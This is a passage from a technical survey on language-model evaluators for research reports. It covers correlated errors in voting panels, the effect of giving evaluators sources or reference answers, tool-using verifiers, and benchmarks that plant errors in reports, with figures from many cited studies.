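and the verdict can reflect anything about the world that training left in $\theta$. An evaluator whose training data included the official bus statistics might reject the 40% without any document. The limit of one half applies only if the two states of the world leave the weights identical as well as the input, as they would for a figure published after training ended. When the weights contain a wrong figure, the evaluator can do worse than chance on the claims it affects. Kumar and colleagues call this stored knowledge a second channel, but a partial and unreliable one. It is likely to be least useful for recent or obscure facts, which are a common reason for ordering a research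 report.

### Votes that share their errors

On many claims, an evaluator has some relevant knowledge and is right more often than not. Voting can help with these claims if the votes go wrong in different places. Take an evaluator that returns the wrong verdict on 30% of claims. If five votes err independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.16$$

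With 25 votes, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 2% of claims. More generally, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 shows that if voters are independent and each is better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

Now suppose that 20 of the 30 percentage points are errors that all votes share. The majority is always wrong on that fifth of the claims. On the remaining 80%, each vote errs with a probability of 10/80, or 12.5%, and a majority of five errs with a probability of about 1.6%. The total is

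$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.016 \approx 0.21$$

Five votes therefore reduce the error rate from 30% to 21%. More votes can bring it very close to 20%, but never below.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, with 71 models on Helm and 349 on HuggingFace. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option on average 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, where it would give 13%.

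Choosing models from different companies reduced this overlap only slightly. With accuracy and the other recorded features held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. An evaluator can likewise overlook a report writer's misconceptions when it shares them.

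More recent models show the same pattern on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

### What a panel of evaluators is worth

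A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between evaluators' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. In the example with shared errors, $\bar{\rho}$ is about 0.58, so five votes are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes. As $n$ grows, the effective number of votes approaches a limit of $1/\bar{\rho}$.

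Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to the three-way test of whether a source supports a claim. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the nine votes were worth 2.2 independent votes. The models were wrong on about 32% of items on average, and their majority vote was wrong on 28%. Kohli estimates that the majority vote of independent voters with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 6%.

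All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models could see both sentences, so missing evidence did not cause the shared errors. Some may not be errors in the usual sense, because the dataset includes sentences that people read in different ways. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by human disagreement, but most of the panel's shortfall from independent voting remained. The best single model matched the panel on this dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using an algorithm that estimates each voter's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

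This does not necessarily contradict Verga and colleagues. Kohli explains that a panel can beat the average evaluator even when its weaker members outvote its best one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) included much stronger models in a test where evaluators chose the better of two answers. Ten votes from five small open models, each given two prompts, were worth about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for evaluators, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were worth 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models had an average accuracy of 71% and an error correlation of 0.60, very close to the invented example. Their majority vote was right on only 68% of those pairs, so voting did not help.

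Errors of strong and weak models were much less correlated, at 0.07 on RewardBench. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes on that test from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel scored 91.5%, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%. The mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, with 71.3%. Hossain and colleagues explicitly caution that the effective number of votes doesn't by itself predict a panel's accuracy, since an evaluator can be independent because it makes many errors that stronger models avoid.

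A panel can also be useful when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual member. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a vote from another family added more than another prompt within the same family.

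### Consistency between writing and checking

Agreement between samples is one form of self-consistency. Another is applying the same standard when writing and when checking, which a builder may want from a model that reviews its own drafts. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured this by asking a model to produce something with a given property and then asking the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answered the new question.

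Twelve such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts, showed large differences in consistency. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 generated the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then classified its own example as lacking at least one of them.

To test whether consistent models are also reliable, Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often each model reproduced medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors. After controlling for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. The estimated coefficient of 1.116 means that the odds of reproducing a mistake roughly tripled between chance-level and perfect consistency.

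The evidence for this link is thin. It comes from a comparison of only ten models, and the more cautious of the two significance tests gives $p = 0.036$. A given model did not make detectably more mistakes on the concepts it handled more consistently, and the coefficient fell to 0.147 once the analysis removed differences between models. The link also became much weaker when the analysis left out one test, of whether a model endorses a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to answer "yes" could score well on consistency and also accept bad medical advice, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. The study gives a good reason not to choose an evaluator for its consistency alone, but it does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

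### Where internal checks work

The data-processing inequality limits the information available to a checker, but a checker can also fail because it did not work out what its input already determines. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to find its answer, so a second attempt can correct a mistake in the first without an outside source.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied checking without a reference answer. Each of 15 models solved problems and checked the solutions of all the others, seeing only the problem and the proposed solution. On one group of 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the difference was only 2.5 points, so checking without a reference answer nearly made up for the solver's smaller size.

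The benefit declined as the solvers improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible mistakes, while strong models more often made an early error and then reasoned from it coherently, which made the error hard to notice. Errors can be hard to notice for the same reason in a well-written research report built on one wrong figure.

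Zhou and colleagues also looked at how checkers rejected correct solutions. The checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of the checks that rejected a correct solution in the hard group, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution and was using its wrong answer as the reference.

The strongest case for internal checks comes from *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), in which Lee and Liang trained models on solutions the models had written and checked themselves. For each question, the model wrote up to eight solutions and put each through three checks. It reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original, looked for factual or logical errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. The strictest setting ran every check five times and kept only solutions that passed every time. The training used no answer key, stronger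 teacher or feedback from tools.

Qwen3-4B improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on the problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another competition, HMMT. The average gain in mathematics was 8.4 points; the 16.7 points reported in the abstract is the sum of the two gains. Average scores also rose in science and coding, and for models of two other sizes. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at coding. A simpler filter that checked only whether a solution was correct gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, so repetition alone does not explain the gain from the three-part check.

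These gains are evidence that a model can select better training examples from its own work. The process did use some outside information, since Lee and Liang used validation problems with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They also compared the settings on the test problems, which probably makes the best setting look somewhat better than it is. They warn that the method can reinforce systematic mistakes or make a model more confident in flawed reasoning. The questions came from mathematics, science and coding, and success on them is weak evidence that a model can check last year's bus sales from memory.

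Consistency can help decide which claims in a report to check first. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests using semantic entropy as a safety gate, with more trust in answers whose samples agree. In Kohli's results, the panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of them. These figures and the overall accuracy imply that its majority was wrong on about 37% of the other 681. Sending only the split decisions to a more expensive check would have covered about nine in ten of the panel's errors, but would have meant checking two thirds of the items.

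Sorting works much less well when most errors are shared. In the example with five votes, 1,000 claims would produce about 390 split decisions and 610 unanimous ones. The majority would be wrong on only 13 of the split decisions but on 200 of the unanimous ones, so a builder who searched for evidence only where the votes differed would miss most of the errors. To find out whether most errors are shared, the builder also has to check some unanimous verdicts against sources. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the evaluators are and which mistakes they share.

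## Experiments that change only what the evaluator sees

A researcher can measure how much worse an evaluator performs without a source by running it twice on the same text, once with the source and once without. Kumar and colleagues did this on seven public datasets of short texts, including answers to questions, news summaries, translations and single claims.

The source-blind evaluator received the text and, on most datasets, a list of the kinds of error to look for. The source-informed evaluator also received the material that the text had to be consistent with, such as the retrieved passages or the news article. Only the context $C$ in $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$ changed, while the model, the settings and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The correct verdicts came from existing human labels or from a program that checked the text.

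The study is a company preprint from October 2026. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance, but they kept them in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't fully check when they were written. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed, while the main comparisons between source-blind and source-informed evaluators mostly met their thresholds. The direction of those comparisons therefore deserves more trust than their exact sizes.

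### The source against a more expensive evaluator

In one test, Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether a document supported each of 1,100 human-labelled claims from 11 smaller datasets. The models saw either the claim alone or the claim and the document. Their balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

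Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini, but without the source document their balanced accuracy differed by at most 0.022. Adding the document raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 0.221 and improved it on all 11 datasets. Much of the gain came from Gemini wrongly flagging fewer supported claims, 15% instead of 43%. These figures imply that Gemini also caught more of the unsupported claims, about 74% instead of about 58%.

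The same three models also looked for errors in RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the faulty text. The dataset's scoring method compares the characters an evaluator quotes with those the annotators marked, and combines precision and recall into a score called F1. Opus scored 0.217 without the passages, lower than Gemini's 0.336 with them. When both had the passages, Opus, the better model, scored higher, at 0.476. Without the passages, the evaluators flagged between 73% and 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors.

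Three commercial models are too few to show that no model could compensate for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues describe their result as a plateau over a narrow range of evaluators.

### Deciding whether a complaint found the error

Some of the study's figures also depend on how Kumar and colleagues decided whether an evaluator's free-text complaint referred to the error that the annotators marked. Their strict method gives credit if the complaint quotes text that overlaps with the marked error, while their generous method gives credit if a small language model judges that the complaint identifies the error.

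The two methods lead to different conclusions on 562 marked errors from RAGTruth. Under the generous method, giving the evaluator the passages raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under the strict method, the share went from 95% to 92%, which could be noise. Without the passages, the evaluator quoted so much of each answer that its quotations overlapped with most of the errors, whether or not it had understood what was wrong.

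The generous method is more plausible, but it relies on a language model to decide whether a complaint matches an error. Kumar and colleagues had a second model repeat a sample of these decisions on RAGTruth, and it agreed on 92% for the source-blind evaluator and 96% for the source-informed one. They also paired complaints with errors from unrelated answers, and the matching model wrongly accepted only 3 of 300. No person read the decisions. The balanced accuracies on the 1,100 claims and the F1 scores don't depend on these decisions, so they are safer evidence that the source helps. The recall figures in the next few experiments use the generous method.

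### A check for contradictions inside the text

A builder without access to the sources might try to strengthen the evaluator by checking whether the text contradicts itself. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 400 RAGTruth answers with errors and 100 without. Adding a contradiction detector to the source-blind evaluator reduced its recall from 0.648 to 0.299. False alarms also fell, from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer. (These counts are high partly because any complaint from any of three runs counted.)

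Recall and false alarms both fell by more than half, roughly as they would if the evaluator had flagged errors less often. The marked errors contradicted the retrieved passages, but the answers were internally consistent.

### When the source adds little or does harm

On news summaries, the source helped only by reducing false alarms. The source-blind evaluator flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the errors. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, although recall alone would have made the evaluator look worse with the article.

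The benefit should depend on where the evidence for an error is. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence was outside the text. Access to the source lowered recall by 0.10 on average where all the evidence was in the text, and raised it by 0.21 where all of it was outside. The rank correlation between the amount of outside evidence and the change in recall was 0.646, just above the threshold of 0.6 they had set.

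That correlation falls to 0.578 without the English-to-German and English-to-Russian translations. In those two sets, showing the evaluator the English original reduced its recall by 7 and 11 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original drew the evaluator's attention towards meaning and away from other faults. They tested only one evaluator, but the result is a reason to run some checks, such as those for style and grammar, without the source.

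### The wrong source, and part of the right one

More context is useful only if it is relevant. In another RAGTruth experiment, Kumar and colleagues replaced each source with one of similar length from a different item in the same type of task.

| Material given to the evaluator | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
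| Correct source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

Giving the evaluator the wrong source raised recall, because an evaluator that flags more text catches more errors by accident. It also raised false alarms by 69%. The same could happen with a research report if a program fetched the wrong page for a citation. An evaluator given sales figures for another region might reject the whole passage about buses, including the correct parts.

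Irrelevant documents lowered recall much less when the evaluator also had the correct source. Adding two, five and ten of them reduced recall from 0.923 to 0.903, 0.887 and 0.873 respectively. This is encouraging for systems that give the evaluator every page the writer opened, though that may mean hundreds of pages.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the evaluator on 166 answers to questions, showing it only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Its recall was 0.908, or 98% of the 0.927 it reached with the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the test did not meet its criterion for success, which allowed no increase.

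The 98% is less impressive given that when the evaluator received the source *without* those sentences, its recall was still 0.870, or 94% of the original. False alarms nearly tripled, however, so the nearest sentences apparently matter most for clearing correct claims. An excerpt can also omit a qualification that appears elsewhere on the page. If "first half of 2025" appears in the heading of source 4 but not in the sentence with the 40%, an evaluator that sees only that sentence may pass the annual claim.

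The easiest improvement was to number the source sentences and require the evaluator to cite one for every complaint. False alarms fell by 14%, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell by only half a percentage point. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that false alarms would fall by at least 25%. The sample had only 33 error-free answers, so the total fell from 111 false alarms to about 95, in a single run with one evaluator. Still, the change takes almost no effort, and it gives the writer a sentence to check before acting on a complaint.

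Telling the evaluator exactly what the answer had to do had a larger effect on false alarms. In an experiment that combined several inputs on the same 166 answers, these requirements removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, and showing the source raised recall by 0.322. Showing the user's question improved neither. This breakdown covers only the language-model evaluator. Kumar and colleagues made it after the failure of their original prediction, which also covered a different kind of checker.

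### A reference beside the source

Many builders already have a reference, an answer or report that someone has accepted as good. It is shorter than the sources and easier to compare with a draft, so it looks like a convenient substitute for them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 310 news summaries for which the dataset also provides a summary written by a person. The evaluator judged the summaries sentence by sentence under four conditions:

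| Material given with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 0.544 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 0.535 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 0.739 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 | 70% |

The reference alone did not improve the evaluator's performance. The article alone raised precision by 0.195, but adding the reference reduced that gain by 0.160, or 82%. Two more runs of both reference conditions gave almost the same balanced accuracies, but the result comes from only one evaluator and one dataset.

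A news article contains more facts than a summary can hold, so two good summaries can select different ones. If a correct sentence reports a fact that the reference summary leaves out, an evaluator that relies on the reference will call it unsupported. This explains why the evaluator made mistakes when it had only the reference. The reason it made the same mistake when it also had the article is less clear. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it mostly compared the two short summaries because that was easier than searching the article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this explanation.

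The result was reversed on questions with a single answer. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers, the evaluator's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question alone, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer. With both the passage and the reference, accuracy was 0.051 higher than with the passage alone but slightly lower than with the reference alone.

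Part of the reference's advantage comes from the fact that correct answers usually repeat it, which makes them easy for the evaluator to pass. A fairer comparison is the share of invented answers the evaluator caught, which was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. Kumar and colleagues ran this test after their planned experiments and label it exploratory, but the results were nearly the same all three times.

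### References written by people and by models

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger evidence for giving evaluators reference answers. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and had people with finance degrees mark each answer as correct or incorrect. They then had five of the models evaluate the answers with no reference, with a reference the evaluator had written itself, or with one a person had written or corrected.

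They measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two answers, it scored as follows:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | All questions | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
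|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A self-written reference gave some of the benefit in the first column, but the other two columns show that it helped only on questions GPT-4o could already answer. On the rest, GPT-4o's agreement seems to have been lower with its own answer than with no reference, although the margins of error overlap. A human-written reference raised its agreement on these harder questions almost to the level it reached on the easier ones.

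Each verdict was already a majority vote over five samples, but voting can't remove an error that all five share.

If the evaluator can answer most of the questions in a test set itself, its weak agreement on the hard ones is easy to overlook in its overall score.

A good reference can partly replace a good evaluator, but in fewer cases than the paper's abstract suggests. When grading one answer at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. GPT-4o did better at choosing between two answers, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

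Krumdick and colleagues also found that a reference's correctness mattered more than who had written it. On questions that people had confirmed GPT-4o answered correctly, human-written references gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's own answers gave 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. With no reference the kappa was 0.46, and with a deliberately wrong one it was 0.21, because evaluators rejected correct answers that disagreed with it.

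References can be wrong even in a widely used test set. Krumdick and colleagues examined the 40 reference answers for mathematics and reasoning in MT-Bench, all written by GPT-4, and found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One of the 15 was for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 lost a minus sign, calculated the area as 0 instead of 3, and concluded that the triangle didn't exist.

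An unrelated reference, taken from another question, did no clear harm and gave a kappa of 0.50. This seems to conflict with the RAGTruth experiment, where unrelated sources did damage. The tasks probably explain the difference, because an evaluator judging whether an answer is correct can ignore an irrelevant reference and use its own knowledge, while judging whether a source supports a text requires using the source, and an irrelevant source supports almost nothing.

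The people who labelled the answers could see the same human-written references as the evaluator, and a builder should discount the advantage this gives those references. If a reference contained a mistake or favoured one reading of an ambiguous question, the labels and the evaluator would probably both follow it, and their agreement would look like accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues had each reference for their new business and finance questions verified at least twice, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

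### When a reference is enough

The two studies are consistent once we account for how many different answers are acceptable. Let $A(w)$ be the set of acceptable texts when the world is in state $w$, and let the reference $r$ be one member of that set. If a question has only one acceptable answer, apart from differences in wording, then $r$ determines the whole set, and any answer that disagrees with it is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues deliberately used questions of this kind.

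For a news summary, $A(w)$ is very large, so a sentence that doesn't match $r$ may be an error or may belong to another acceptable summary. An evaluator needs the article to tell which, because the reference alone isn't enough. An evaluator given both documents has the information it needs, but the results on news summaries show that it may not use that information.

A research report as a whole resembles the summary, because two competent writers will choose different facts about the market for electric buses. But many of its individual claims resemble the single-answer questions. For example, official statistics give one figure for the growth of bus sales in 2025, so a reference that gives 22% is good evidence against the claim of 40%.

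These results favour references made up of separate questions and answers, such as nuggets, over a complete model report placed beside the sources. This is an inference from short texts, since neither study tested the arrangement on long reports. It also assumes that someone has checked the answers, and Krumdick and colleagues needed about an hour to create each of their business and finance questions.

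### Evaluators that search the web or run code

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that chooses the better of two answers and can look for its own evidence with three tools: a fact checker that uses web search, a program that runs code, and a variant of that program for mathematics.

The evaluator first decides which tools suit the answers. If none does, it hands the decision to an ordinary evaluator. The fact checker splits each answer into small factual statements, rewrites each one to make sense on its own, and searches the web for support. The language model then reads all the tools' results and chooses an answer. It judges the search results itself, without a separate check that the pages are reliable.

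To test evaluators on long factual answers, Findeis and colleagues took pairs of texts on the same topic and inserted errors into one text in each pair. GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the right text 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. With a more elaborate prompt, ArenaHard, it scored 78% without tools and 80% with them, so the prompt alone added 15 percentage points. ArenaHard has the model write its own answer before comparing the two texts, so on this dataset, self-generated material provided most of the gain that web search gave the simple prompt.

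The gains were much larger on difficult programming problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved from 31% to 71%, and the ArenaHard evaluator from 38% to 72%. Without tools, all the evaluators scored below chance. The correct programs came with the dataset, while GPT-4 wrote the failing ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the evaluators preferred the style of a related model. Running the code removed that preference, which probably explains part of the gain. Few claims in a research report can be tested as decisively as a program can by running it.

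Results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the evaluators with tools were right about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard without tools was right more often than any of them. On another mathematical dataset, the evaluators with tools did better than ArenaHard. The tools also helped with short factual answers and simpler mathematics, but reduced accuracy on easy programming tasks by up to 9 percentage points. Ordinary evaluators were already right on more than 97% of those tasks, which left more room for the tools to introduce mistakes than to correct them.

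Findeis and colleagues examined 30 cases outside the intended subjects in which the evaluator with tools chose wrongly. In 9 it had picked an unsuitable tool, for example by checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18 it was also wrong without tools. Across all tests on such subjects, accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The fall was small largely because the system passed 73.9% of cases to the ordinary evaluator.

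These experiments changed more than what the evaluator saw. The version with tools also broke the text into statements and made many more model calls, and either change could help without outside evidence. A fairer test of web search would compare it with a version that keeps those steps but returns empty or irrelevant results. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison with ArenaHard offers a more lasting lesson, that a builder who tests search only against a weak prompt will overestimate what search adds.

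### Having the source and using it

The evaluators that Kumar and colleagues tested on single claims were wrong about a fifth of the time, even with the correct document. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how well evaluators work with the source. Its test set, ContextualJudgeBench, contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with the context the writer was supposed to use.

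The evaluator has to apply four criteria in order. It first checks whether a refusal to answer is justified. If both texts give a real answer, the one more faithful to the context wins. Between equally faithful texts the more complete one wins, and between equally complete texts the more concise one wins. In one pair, both answers correctly name the basketball team that had the first pick in the 2015 draft. One answer should lose because it adds a claim that isn't in the context, that another team had the first pick in 2018.

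The best of 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and the best model trained specifically as an evaluator scored 51.4%. These scores measure "consistent accuracy", which normally means the evaluator must choose correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would get about 25%, not 50%. Xu and colleagues also found that giving evaluators more computation when judging could lower their performance.

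All the evaluators had the context, so the test can't show how much the context helped. An evaluator can also understand the source and still fail, for example by preferring a longer answer when it should choose the concise one. Xu and colleagues instructed a language model to write some of the weaker texts by omitting facts or adding unsupported ones, and such faults may differ from those that occur naturally. Still, the scores show that an evaluator with the right document can make many wrong choices, especially when it has to weigh several criteria.

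Length seems to be one obstacle. Kumar and colleagues tested summaries of long documents and found that showing the evaluator the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, which is within the margin of error. On dialogues, the gain was also small, from 0.614 to 0.639. The documents contained the evidence, but the evaluator apparently failed to find or use it.

They tried two remedies on the long documents. Selecting the most relevant sentences, which had preserved most of the recall on short answers, left balanced accuracy roughly unchanged (0.692 before and 0.680 after). Asking the evaluator to restate the document before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Restating the scoring instructions instead gave an even lower balanced accuracy, so some of the loss may come from the extra step itself.

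The texts in these experiments are far shorter than research reports. Even the longest contexts in ContextualJudgeBench have just under 10,000 tokens, less than the finished text of a typical report. A builder can shorten the task by having the evaluator check one claim against one page, as citation checkers do. That is closer to the experiment with 1,100 claims, where the source helped most clearly.

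## Tests on research reports with known errors

To test an evaluator, researchers have to know which of its verdicts are right. People had already labelled the errors in most of the short texts used so far. Research reports are harder to label because one report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check. Some researchers therefore plant errors in real reports, so they know where at least some of the errors are.

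### What specialists miss on their own

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested people with planted errors before testing software. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and three deep research systems answered them. Each student then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking and judged about 40 claims from each against the whole literature, not only the cited sources. Huang and colleagues told the students that the batches of claims contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

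The hidden tests were 143 claims with known answers. Of these, 23 were accurate, narrow statements that the cited source supports. The other 120 were sentences from the reports, each with an added error modelled on mistakes that research agents make. One altered sentence credits each of two papers on antibiotic resistance with the other's finding. Another changes one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third calls persistence the main factor in listening scores in a study of 245 users of a language app, when it was one of several.

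Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim unread would have scored 83.9%. They missed many of the planted errors, even though they had chosen the reports themselves. Of the 56 claims they misjudged, at most 23 were accurate, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors (28% to 47%). The sample is small, since 15 reports at three per specialist implies only five specialists.

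Adding more specialists would not easily solve the problem. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a researcher who trains language models was slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on retrieval, a neighbouring topic. Second annotators with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### What changed when agents supplied evidence

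Huang and colleagues then let a software agent challenge the specialists' labels, in a protocol they call Audit-then-Score. The agent checks every claim in the benchmark and, where its verdict differs from the current label, submits that verdict with evidence and reasons. An auditor compares the agent's case with the existing one and changes the label if the agent's is stronger. The agent receives a score only after this step, based on the revised labels.

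The specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a more capable agent each time. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to about 80%, then 86%, then 90.9%. It exceeded the score they would have got by rejecting every claim only after the second audit.

In the first audit, the agent, SmolAgents, was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. The gains came from the specialists, who corrected 32 of their own mistakes after seeing its evidence and made 4 new ones. They also kept a correct verdict in 19 cases where the agent disagreed. Their final verdicts were more accurate than those the specialists or the agent had reached alone.

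On 16 claims, however, the specialist and the agent were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The protocol sends a claim back to the auditor only when the two disagree, so shared errors go unnoticed, as they do in a panel of models. The study also had no comparison group of specialists who rechecked their claims without an agent's evidence, so some of the improvement may come from repeated practice with the same reports.

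When agents replaced the specialists as auditors, the revised verdicts were more accurate than those of the audited agent. It made little difference whether a strong agent audited a weak one or the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. An auditor can combine the evidence two agents found, but further improvement requires an agent that finds more evidence.

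### A verifier that questions each document

DeepFact-Eval, the verifier that Huang and colleagues built, gives each sentence one verdict: supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label. The verifier works in these steps:

1. It reads the whole report to find out what the sentence refers to.
2. It writes up to five search queries aimed at different parts of the literature.
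3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarises them.
4. It asks each document follow-up questions about details that matter to the claim but may be missing from the summary.
5. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If not, it can search once more before it gives a verdict and its reasons.

The fourth step is the main difference from an ordinary search agent. In the bus example, a summary of the press release might say that electric bus sales rose 40%. A follow-up question about the period would show that the figure covers only half a year.

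The test set has 621 claims, including the 143 hidden ones. For scoring, Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported". The table compares DeepFact-Eval with a general research agent, GPT-Researcher, and with four checkers that match claims against search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine returns. All used GPT-4.1. The column for unsupported claims shows the share that each checker caught. This share is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported.

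| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught (approximate) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore (snippets) | 52.5% | 37.0% | 77% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT (snippets) | 55.0% | 51.2% | 61% | Negligible |
| SAFE (snippets) | 55.9% | 40.6% | 80% | Negligible |
| FIRE (snippets) | 58.5% | 58.3% | 59% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 22% | \$0.18 |
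| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 77% | \$1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of five | 77.9% | 88.2% | 62% | \$0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, groups of ten | 76.3% | 89.0% | 56% | \$0.21 |

All four snippet checkers scored below the 61% that a program would get by calling every claim supported. GPT-Researcher has much higher plain accuracy than SAFE, but both have a balanced accuracy of about 0.60, compared with 0.82 for DeepFact-Eval. SAFE catches as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval but also rejects most of the supported ones, while GPT-Researcher accepts nearly every claim.

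### Why the other checkers fail

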